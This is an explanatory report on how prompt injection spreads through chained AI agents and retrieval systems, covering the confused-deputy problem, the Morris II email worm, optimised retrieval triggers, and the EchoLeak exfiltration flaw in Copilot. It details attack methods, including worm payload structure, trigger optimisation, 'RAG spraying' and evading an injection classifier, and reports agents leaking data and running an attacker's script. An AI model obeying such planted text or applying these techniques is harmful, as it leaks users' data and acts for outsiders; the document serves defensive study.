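# How compromise spreads through chained AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation

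## How agent chains and retrieval work, and what a credential proves

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, search internal documents and write software, and have begun to connect them so that one agent can hand parts of a request to others. Many of these systems also read from searchable document stores. Both arrangements bring text written by outsiders into programs that hold access rights. An email from a stranger can reach an agent that files tickets or changes customer records, and if the email steers that agent, the agent's output may steer the next one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that harm arises from a combination of authorised actions, which need not be harmful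 individually.

In a hypothetical example, an employee in purchasing asks the company's assistant to summarize a supplier's record before a contract renewal and file a ticket for anything that needs follow-up. The assistant is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. It first calls a retrieval agent, which searches the company's document store, and then a ticketing agent, which files tickets. The store holds the company's contracts as well as emails and PDFs that suppliers sent in.

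### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. A program called the harness combines general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model produces either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness, not the model, carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, summarise this cycle as plan, act, observe, and do not count a system without it as an agent.

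Codex sends the full history with every request, so the prompt keeps growing, and Bolin notes that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A paragraph from the second tool result is therefore still in the input when the model chooses its fortieth tool call. When the conversation nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not keep the paragraph's substance.

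Codex sends the credential separately, in the Authorization header of the web request, outside the text that the model processes. A server can check exactly whether the key in that header is valid, but no comparable check exists for a paragraph in the body.

In a chain of agents, one agent calls another much as it would call a tool. The orchestrator's model writes a task description, and the harness sends it to the other agent. That agent runs its own loop and returns a final message, which the harness appends to the orchestrator's prompt.

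### Instructions and data in one prompt

Older software separates commands from data, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this separation a cornerstone of operating-system security. Programs that neglect it can be attacked. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly built site inserts it into its own command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command.

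*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A language model processes its prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from everything before it. The developer's instruction and the document that follows it are both processed as tokens in that sequence.

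Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model writes text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the screening system. Indirect injection matters most for chains of agents, since an attacker only has to get text into something that some agent will read.

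Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping outside content in delimiters, attaching role labels such as "user" or "tool", and adding warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates all of these as useful practices that create no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested what the labels do inside models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model assigns to a stretch of text. The training data was identical web text wrapped in each role's labels in turn, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. When the researchers ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, the scores for the model's own reasoning depended on its wording and hardly at all on its labels. Those passages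 scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text.

Confusion about roles also predicts whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak private data, success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but the measurement is taken before the model outputs its first word, and a separate experiment supports a causal link. When Ye and colleagues rephrased injected text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The models all date from 2025, so the exact rates may be out of date. Ordinary planted commands already mostly failed against these models, succeeding in 0 to 2% of attempts on all but one, where they succeeded in 26%. Training evidently helps against familiar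 attacks, but the probes suggest that it does so without teaching models to track where text came from.

Could better training close the gap completely? David C thinks probably not. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim a proof that no method working purely inside the model can guarantee it. One step of the proof asks how well an ideal observer could tell, from the model's internal representation of a text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

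$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie: 0 if they coincide, 1 if they do not overlap anywhere. A distance of 0.98 leaves an error rate of 1%, and only a distance of exactly 1 brings it to zero. For single words the overlap is plain, because the word "write" starts out as the same list of numbers in an instruction and in an email. Deeper in the network, where representations also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap. They don't derive it, so the proof is weakest exactly where a defender would hope to train the two apart, and the probe experiments are better evidence that current models fail to do so. On the other hand, the formula gives an average over typical text, and an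 attacker is free to pick text from the overlap. A 1% average error may be little comfort.

The proof does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call is allowed. David C similarly advises focusing on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document store for passages relevant to a query and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then answer from material that was never in its training data, such as last week's supplier emails.

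A retrieval system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. A program splits each document into passages, typically a few paragraphs long and often overlapping so that a sentence near a cut keeps its context. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the passage's embedding. Embedding models are trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program saves each vector with its passage.

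When a query arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*, and the search program scores each stored passage, with vector *d*, by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only direction. In an invented three-dimensional example, the query vector is (2, 1, 0). A passage at (4, 2, 0) points the same way and scores 1. One at (1, 2, 0) scores 4/5, or 0.8, and one at (0, 1, 2) scores 1/5, or 0.2. The program keeps the *k* best passages, where *k* is a small number that the developer chose. With *k* = 2, it keeps the first two.

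Finally, the harness combines the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into a prompt. Real systems often run keyword search alongside the vector search or use a second model to reorder the results, and large stores use shortcuts to avoid scoring every passage. Even with these refinements, the model still receives the instructions and the text from the store in a single sequence.

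The formula uses only the query's vector and the passage's vector, so the score doesn't account for who wrote the passage, how old it is or whether it is true. Anyone who can get a document into the store can therefore compete for one of the *k* places by writing about the right subject, and one place may be enough. A careful company will also filter results by the employee's permissions, so that someone in purchasing gets no passages from personnel files, but this filter doesn't check who wrote a passage.

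### API keys, tokens and scopes

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. A credential, such as an API key, token or certificate, is what the caller presents to establish its identity or right of access.

An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer or a program. The program sends the key with each request, and the service looks up which account the key belongs to. Keys often stay valid until somebody revokes them, and many give access to everything the account can reach.

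OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a person's account at a service without the person handing over a password. The person signs in on the service's own login page, reads a list of the permissions the program is requesting and approves it. The login system then issues the program an access token. Each permission on the list is called a scope, such as "read documents" or "create tickets", and the token works only within the scopes it carries. Access tokens usually expire quickly, but a longer-lived refresh token lets the program get new ones without involving the person again. Programs can also obtain tokens in their own name without a person present, which suits agents that run in the background.

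API keys and most OAuth tokens work as bearer tokens, meaning anyone who holds one can use it. The service can't tell a thief with a copy from the rightful owner. A certificate is harder for a thief to use, because the caller must also prove that it holds a private key, which it never sends.

A valid token proves only that the caller holds a string the service issued for a certain account, that the string has not expired, and that the requested operation falls within its scopes. The token contains no information about who wrote the text that led to the request. A scope can restrict an agent to creating tickets, but it cannot restrict the agent to the tickets the employee wanted.

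### The confused deputy

This gap is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

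No check failed, and Hardy explains why the obvious repairs would not have worked. The compiler could not refuse to write to any file in its own directory, because someone might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could not refuse the billing file by name either, because other sensitive files existed and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the operators added one. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the customer and the operators, but no way to state which it was using for a given write. The term "confused deputy" still means a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

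Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them, and knowing the file's name would not help.

David C applies the idea to language models and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. The comparison holds up well, but the agent's case is worse. The compiler's two tasks were distinct pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, the employee's request and a stranger's planted sentence arrive in the same prompt, and the resulting tool call does not show which of them produced it. Capabilities would still limit the damage, since a ticketing agent that holds a capability for one ticket can spoil only that ticket.

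### The supplier request, hop by hop

A hop is one transfer of content or authority from a store, tool or agent to the next agent. The table follows the supplier request through its hops, from the employee's login to the ticket system, in a plausible and fairly careful set-up.

| From and to | Credential check | Text that passes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to orchestrator | The employee's company login | The request, with anything the employee pasted into it |
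| Orchestrator to retrieval agent | The orchestrator's API key | The search task, as the orchestrator's model worded it |
| Document store to retrieval agent | The retrieval agent's OAuth token, with a scope for reading documents | Every sentence in the top *k* passages, whoever wrote it |
| Retrieval agent to orchestrator | None beyond the connection already open | The retrieval agent's digest of the passages |
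| Orchestrator to ticketing agent | The orchestrator's API key | The instruction to file a ticket, and its details |
| Ticketing agent to ticket system | The ticketing agent's OAuth token, with a scope for creating tickets | The contents of the ticket |

Suppose an outsider posing as the supplier emails the purchasing mailbox a PDF containing a passage that instructs AI assistants to have the supplier's bank details changed. The store indexes the PDF overnight. The employee's question is about this supplier, so the passage ranks high and enters the retrieval agent's prompt. If the model follows the passage, or just repeats it, the new bank details appear in the digest that the internal agent writes for the orchestrator. Provenance, the record of where content came from and which agents have handled it, is lost at this point unless the developers built the system to pass it along. The orchestrator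 requests a ticket with the new details, the ticketing agent presents a valid token with the right scope, and the ticket system accepts it. Every credential check worked correctly, but the request now in the finance department's queue originated with an outsider.

The PDF doesn't need to contain an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can reach the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. If the PDF just stated a false account number, it could produce the same ticket, even in a system that perfectly separated instructions from data.

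David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an orchestrator that read the digest of a supplier's PDF would have only a supplier's rights. Suppliers cannot file internal tickets, so the attack would fail. But the orchestrator also couldn't file the follow-up ticket that the employee had asked for, at least until a person approved it, which partly explains why a company might not adopt the rule.

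Under delegation, the ticketing agent acts for the employee under its own identity, and the log records both. Under impersonation, it uses the employee's identity, so the log shows only the employee. Standards such as token exchange are designed to carry both identities along a chain, but even an accurate log of who called whom would omit the author of the PDF. All the agents here belong to one company, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance, so that company can inspect and change every link. If the ticketing agent came from another firm, the orchestrator might have no information about it beyond its agent card, a document that lists an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements.

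Several of these weaknesses have entries in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, released on 10 December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) covers agents that inherit more authority than they should. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a powerful access token that leaks during a handoff to a lesser agent that an attacker can reach. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers content planted in an agent's memory or document store that affects later tasks, as the supplier's PDF does. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. Cascading Failures (ASI08), according to SC Media's account of the OWASP document, occur when an initial defect is amplified into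 system-wide impact. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a false alarm from one security agent that leads others to shut down a healthy network. Of these four entries, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, gives a named case only for memory poisoning, an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, although the list's leaders insist that the risks are not theoretical.

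## Morris II: an email worm that spreads through retrieval

The supplier's PDF passed through one company's agents and ended up in a ticket, whereas a worm keeps spreading because each system it reaches passes a copy on to others. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm that targets email assistants that use retrieval. They named it Morris II, after the worm that a Cornell student released on the early internet in 1988. Unlike the original, which was a program, Morris II is a self-replicating prompt, meaning injected text that makes a model copy the text into its output and so exposes the next reader to it.

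### From one mailbox to the next

Suppose Dana and Luis work at different companies, and each has an email assistant that uses retrieval to draft messages. An attacker sends Dana an email that contains an ordinary paragraph about her company, followed by instructions for the model. Her assistant indexes incoming mail automatically, so it computes an embedding of the email and adds it to the index even if Dana never reads it.

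The attacker's email has no effect until a search retrieves it. Some days later, Luis writes to Dana, and she asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mail for messages similar to his, and the attacker's email is among the *k* best matches. The model then writes a normal reply, adds a copy of the attacker's instructions, and lists private details from the other retrieved emails. Dana sends the draft, and Luis's assistant indexes it. His mailbox now holds the same instructions in a message from someone he knows. The worm can also spread when Dana asks the assistant to write a new email on a given subject or expand a few lines she wrote.

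Cohen and colleagues write this as

$$G^{\,n-1}(pre_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_1 \,\|\, suf_1) \rightarrow pre_n \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_n \,\|\, suf_n$$

where *G* is the model, the exponent counts how often the text has passed through it, and the double bars join pieces of text end to end. Three pieces stay the same at every stop: *j*, a jailbreak that talks the model out of its usual rules, *r*, the instruction to copy, and *m*, the instruction to do harm. The harmless text around them (*pre* and *suf*) changes with each email, and so does *p*, the stolen data.

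The attacker does nothing after the first email and receives nothing. Injected text can change what the assistant writes, but the email program determines where the message goes, so Dana's details reach Luis and not the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing the users.

They call the worm "zero-click" because nobody has to open a link or an attachment. The name is fair, but in the scenario above Dana still has to send a draft that ends with a block of strange instructions and a list of private details. An attacker could hide the instructions with invisible characters, though the private details would still show. An assistant that sends replies without review would remove this obstacle. The worm would stop spreading at an assistant that doesn't index incoming mail automatically, or whose drafts nobody sends.

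### How often the three conditions held

Morris II spreads when the search retrieves the email and the model reproduces the instructions in it. For the worm to do damage, the model also has to carry out the harmful action. Cohen and colleagues scored each of these three conditions as 0 or 1 and multiplied the success rates to get a combined rate. A copy with one altered word scored 0 even if it would still have worked, but a single leaked item was enough to score 1 for harm.

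The test emails came from Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public after it went bankrupt in 2001. The researchers picked 20 employees at random and took 50 received and 50 sent emails from each, 2,000 in all. They put each employee's emails in a separate store and added the worm to it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 drafts, 1,000 for each of the three ways the worm could travel.

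With 20 emails in the prompt, the combined rate was around 20% for both replies and expanded drafts. The rate was lower for new emails written from a subject line. The worm opened with a paragraph about Enron, but Enron employees' subject lines did not mention the company, so the search had less to match. From the 20% figure, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new client about once in every five emails a user sends or receives.

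That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. Each search retrieved 20 of 100 emails, so an email picked at random would also have entered the prompt a fifth of the time. If the mailbox held 10,000 emails and each search still retrieved 20, a random email would enter the prompt once in 500 searches. A well-aimed worm might be retrieved far more often than that, but the experiment gives little reason to think that this one would.

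The separate retrieval tests support the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues compared five 63-word openings with the search returning 70% of the store, so a random email would be retrieved 70% of the time. The worm email was retrieved 77.1% of the time with the best opening, the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, and 19.5% of the time with a friendly greeting. They also tested the Wikipedia version with five embedding models. When the search returned 60% of the store, it retrieved the worm 57.1% of the time with Google's model, 34.7% with a mid-sized open model and 19.9% with a small one. All three rates are below chance, perhaps because the long block of instructions makes the email's vector less similar to those of ordinary business mail.

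*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at the computer security conference CCS, renames the worm RAGworm. Its abstract reports that each client compromises 20 new clients within the first one to three days. If one email in five succeeds, 20 infections take about 100 emails, so the figure would fit a user who handles 33 to 100 emails a day, each with a different correspondent. The figure would be lower if the retrieval rate were lower.

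An outbreak grows if each infected mailbox infects more than one new mailbox on average, and dies out if it infects fewer. This average can mislead when systems differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two classes of agent, neither of which could sustain a worm by itself. Because each class also infects the other, the overall growth factor is 1.092 per generation, and the worm spreads. Isolating the agents from outside contacts and limiting what they permanently store lowers the factor to 0.381.

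Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II in an email client they wrote themselves, using archived mail and no live mailboxes. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, distinguishes controlled worms from evidence of uncontrolled spread on the public internet, and Morris II is one of the controlled worms.

### Copying accuracy over twenty hops

A worm does little harm if it becomes garbled after two or three hops. To measure how long Morris II stays intact, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm along each one, using each output as the next employee's incoming email. They placed the worm in the prompt by hand at each step, so the test measures copying and harm but not retrieval.

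Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the instructions and leaked data in more than 90% of cases up to the eleventh hop, whether the prompt held 10, 20, 30, 50 or 100 emails. That is a loss of about 1% per hop. At that rate, about 82% of the chains should have survived to the twentieth hop, but the measured rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails. Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output. Randomness alone would not make later hops worse than earlier ones, so something else probably deteriorates along the way, perhaps because each copy arrives with more leftover text around it.

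With 10 emails in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. Both models date from 2024. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary planted commands mostly failed against models from 2025, so the original email would probably do much worse today. But injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning did far better in their tests, so newer models are not immune.

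The worm copied itself more reliably than it leaked accurate data. In a version of the attack that collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were wrong when the prompt held 10 emails, and 37% when it held 100. Gemini often made up a plausible address from a name in an old thread. These errors may not matter much to an attacker who wants to embarrass people, but they would matter to one who wants to sell the list.

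*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that such cascades are feasible, then covers worms that are stored in an agent's own files and survive a restart.

### The Virtual Donkey

Copying itself exactly makes the worm durable but also easier to detect, because ordinary replies rarely repeat long passages of an old email word for word. Cohen and colleagues used this difference to build a detector called the Virtual Donkey.

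The detector compares each draft with every email that was in the prompt, using three standard measures of text overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that both texts share, METEOR also counts slight variations, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The detector keeps the highest score for each measure, and a small statistical classifier uses the three scores to decide whether the draft is a worm. If it flags the draft, the user sees a warning and decides whether to send it. The method is fast and takes little compute because it needs no additional call to a language model.

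Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on 70% of a set of 10,000 drafts, half of them written with the worm in the prompt, and tested it on the rest. They report a true-positive rate of 1.0, meaning that it flagged every worm draft, and a false-positive rate of 0.015, meaning that it also flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. A company whose assistants write 10,000 harmless drafts a day would get

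$$10{,}000 \times 0.015 = 150$$

false alarms a day. If ten of the 10,000 drafts did carry the worm, the staff would see about 160 warnings, of which one in 16 was real. People who get that many false warnings tend to click through them, and the design relies on the user to make the final decision.

Those rates also come from drafts with the same worm text and the same company's mail as the training data. The abstract describes the detector as robust against worms it has not seen, but the results in the appendix are less encouraging. The table shows results for the version with all three measures. "Default" is the classifier's normal threshold, and the last column shows the downside of lowering the threshold enough to catch every worm draft.

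| Test drafts | Worm drafts caught, default | False alarms, default | False alarms when all are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same worm, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New harmful task: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New harmful task: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New harmful task: shop advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 new jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Same worm, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

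So the detector can catch every worm with a tolerable false alarm rate in only one of the five new settings. For the shop advertising, catching every worm would mean 8,770 false alarms per 10,000 harmless drafts. Results are better at the default threshold, where the detector catches at least 98.8% of worms in every setting except the Clinton emails. It may also miss fewer worms than these figures suggest. Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as a worm whenever the worm was in the prompt, so in some of the "missed" drafts the model may have ignored the instructions and copied nothing. The Clinton result is harder to excuse, because a company's mail will differ from Enron's at least as much as the Clinton emails do. At 10,000 harmless drafts a day, a 12.3% false alarm rate would mean 1,230 false alarms a day.

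An adaptive attacker, one who knows how the detector works, would try to reduce the overlap it looks for. The worm could have the model reword its instructions at every hop, or keep them short inside a long, innocent message. Rewording might make the instructions stop working after a few hops, which would at least slow the spread. Cohen and colleagues did not test any of this, and they present the Virtual Donkey as making attacks harder, though it may not stop a determined attacker.

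They also discuss simpler safeguards. A language model could review every draft, but this would require an extra call each time. Length limits would block many long but legitimate emails. An assistant could also index only mail from known senders, or only messages the user has answered, so that a stranger's email never enters the store. This would have kept the attacker's email out of Dana's store, but it would have protected Luis less because his copy came from Dana.

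### The objection that nobody retrieves hostile text

The low retrieval rates in the Morris II tests raise a doubt about indirect prompt injection in general, because it hardly matters how well a model would obey hostile instructions if they almost never reach the prompt. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most experiments on indirect prompt injection skip retrieval by placing the hostile text where the model is certain to read it.

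Chang and colleagues tested this doubt on 11 public search collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, covering subjects such as finance and medicine. In each test they added one hostile document and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. It never did without an added opening to help it get retrieved. They describe the retrieval rates for openings in the style of Morris II's Wikipedia paragraph as "effectively zero" in their setting.

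That "never" applies to a document that consisted of general commands to the model and contained nothing about the subject of the query, so its low similarity is no surprise. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia published in 2024, planted false answers to particular questions and put the question at the start of each planted text. Chang and colleagues repeated it with one planted document per question, on three collections of questions, and had Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, write the answers. The search retrieved the document for 97% to 100% of the questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer to between 58% and 64% of them. Even without the question at the start, the search retrieved the false passages for 56%, 46% and 100% of the questions in the three collections. A search can therefore easily retrieve false information on the right subject, such as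 the supplier's false account number. The barrier mainly protects against instructions unrelated to what the user asked.

Chang and colleagues get past it by dividing the hostile document in two. An attack fragment, *D*, holds the instructions. In front of it stands a trigger fragment, *x*, a string of about ten tokens whose only job is to win retrieval. For a target query *q* and an embedding model *E*, the attacker wants the *x* that maximises

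$$f(x) = \cos\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D)\big)$$

which is the cosine score that the search program will later compute. Trying every string of ten tokens is out of the question, so Chang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, an old technique for searching very large spaces. It draws thousands of random strings, scores them all, and keeps the best fifth. The next batch draws more often on the tokens that appeared in that fifth, and after 30 rounds most of the strings score well. The result can look like a jumble of words loosely related to the question.

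The attacker needs only paid access to the embedding model, not a view of its inner workings or of the document store. With OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model, the attack costs about 21 cents per target query. With ten tokens, the hostile document ranked in the top five results for 94.1% of queries, averaged over the 11 collections. The average fell to 63.0% with five tokens and 28.4% with three. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but competition from other documents did. With ten tokens, the attack did worst on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, at 74.0%, and it tended to fail on queries for which the store already held several very close matches.

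However, the attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask. They also have to guess which embedding model the system uses, because a trigger made for one model may fail on another. Triggers made with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked on only 10% of queries when the system used OpenAI's embeddings, while triggers made with OpenAI's embeddings worked on an average of 74% across the models tested. Many companies buy embeddings from a handful of suppliers, so the model may not be very hard to guess.

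### From retrieval to action

Once a hostile email is in the prompt, it still has to make the agent act on it. To test this, Chang and colleagues gave agents the mailbox of one Enron employee and ten questions on topics that came up often in it, such as how staff confirm a deal with a broker. They planted one hostile email per question and repeated each test five times, so each figure in the table covers 50 runs. The agents ran on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The figures are for the variant that combines the trigger with PoisonedRAG's trick of repeating the user's question. This variant got the email retrieved in 98% to 100% of runs.

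| Effect of one planted email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives the attacker's fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Agent's outgoing email contains a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Agent's outgoing email contains the copied instructions | 18% | 64% |
| Agent sends a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Single agent runs the attacker's script | 2% | 22% |
| Team of agents runs the attacker's script | 80% | 36% |

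The row on copied instructions reports a test of a worm like Morris II, and the results are well short of the near-perfect copying that Cohen and colleagues measured. GPT-4o seems to have resisted copying text that looked like a worm, though it readily passed on the phishing link. The test also covers only one hop. In the planted email, the trigger was outside the part that the model was told to copy, so the next mailbox would receive the instructions without the words that got them retrieved. The reply around them would be on the same subject, which might or might not be enough for them to be retrieved again. Easy retrieval therefore makes the first step of such a worm much more credible, but these experiments don't establish that the worm would keep spreading.

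The jump in the last two rows is the most important result for chains of agents. The script read a secret key used to log in to other computers and sent it to an address that stood in for the attacker's server. Working alone, GPT-4o ran the script in 2% of tests. Chang and colleagues then used Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents, and added an agent that searches email. In the run they reprint, the email agent retrieved the hostile message, which claimed that the IT department required the script. The orchestrator repeated this claim in its instruction to the coding agent. The coding agent supplied the script, and another agent ran it.

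Chang and colleagues suggest that the division of labour is the cause. An agent that only runs code never sees the hostile email or the user's request, and it receives the script from another agent. Provenance was lost in the same way in the supplier example. The researchers reworded the hostile email for the multi-agent test, so the comparison between one agent and a team is imperfect. Still, wording alone seems unlikely to explain a change from 2% to 80%, and GPT-4o mini's results moved in the same direction. The larger model's caution evidently depended on seeing the whole situation, which the team arrangement prevented.

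### Defences at the retrieval stage

Because the trigger targets a particular question, a system might defend against it by rephrasing each question before searching. On most collections, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points. The rate recovered when Chang and colleagues optimised the trigger against several phrasings at once. On MS MARCO, this version had a higher success rate against rephrased questions (79.1%) than the ordinary attack had with no defence (69.8% in that test).

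Another defence is to look for unnatural writing. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and a jumble of trigger words scores high. On a collection of financial questions, hostile documents averaged 154.1 and genuine ones 46.6. But repetition is very easy to predict, and when the researchers pasted the hostile text into the document a second time, its perplexity dropped to 14.4. A filter that removes only high scores would let it through. Flagging very low scores or checking for duplicated passages might catch it, but an attacker would then try to produce text that scores in the normal range.

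Chang and colleagues also blanked out random tokens in stored documents, hoping to hit the trigger. Removing ten tokens had no effect. Removing exactly the trigger's tokens reduced retrieval, but a defender can't easily tell which tokens those are, because many are everyday words such as "business".

None of these defences checks who wrote the document. An assistant that indexed only mail from known senders would exclude the planted email however well its trigger scored, but it would also exclude genuine mail from new contacts. Chang and colleagues tested only pure vector search, not systems that combine it with keyword search or use a second model to reorder the results. They acknowledge that either addition might weaken the attack. Many real products use one of these methods, so the 94.1% rate describes a basic retrieval system better than it predicts the result for any particular product.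 EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot leak company data, shows that commercial systems can also be vulnerable.

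## EchoLeak: one email that made Copilot leak company data

Morris II could copy private details into an email but had no way to send them to its author. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had a flaw called EchoLeak that gave attackers a way to receive private data. Until Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, an outsider could email an employee and receive data from that employee's files and messages, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and built a working attack. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains the attack step by step.

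### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval. When an employee asks a question, it searches the mailbox, chats, files and internal web pages that the employee can open, and adds what it finds to the prompt of an OpenAI model. Outsiders can't log in to Copilot, but anyone can send the employee an email, and the search covers that email too.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot how the company handles parental leave. The search returns the internal policy, a thread about a colleague's absence, and the attacker's email. The email contains instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into the web address of an image. Copilot's answer then includes that image. To display it, the employee's browser sends a request containing the full address to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads the stolen text in the log. No image has to exist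 at the address, so the employee sees at most a broken picture.

The attack could reach anything in the prompt, but not files that the search had left out. Ravia says the prompt included the chat history, the retrieved documents and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name.

As with Morris II, the attack works only if the search retrieves the email, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. Chang and colleagues optimised a few words for one expected question. Aim Labs instead tried to cover many subjects at once, a method Ravia calls RAG spraying. A search usually scores each passage of a long email separately, so the researchers wrote an email with many sections. Each section had a heading on a different personnel subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions.

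Aim Labs had also considered altering the spelling in each copy, because small changes can move a text's vector a long way while leaving the words understandable to the model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7, lower than that between two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. But Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not work out which alterations would spread the copies' vectors well. The plain headings were enough for Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics. The attack is well established as possible, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so its reliability in a large, busy mailbox is unknown.

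### Three safeguards and the gap in each

Microsoft had placed three safeguards along this route, and each would have stopped a simpler version of the attack.

The first was a classifier that screened text for prompt injection before it reached the model. Typical injections address the model directly, for instance by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions, and a classifier trained on such examples can catch many of them. Aim Labs got past the classifier by writing its email as though to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, an assistant or Copilot. A classifier strict enough to block every request to gather information would also block much ordinary business email, which is full of instructions to the reader. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections, which developers need to train such classifiers, are scarce.

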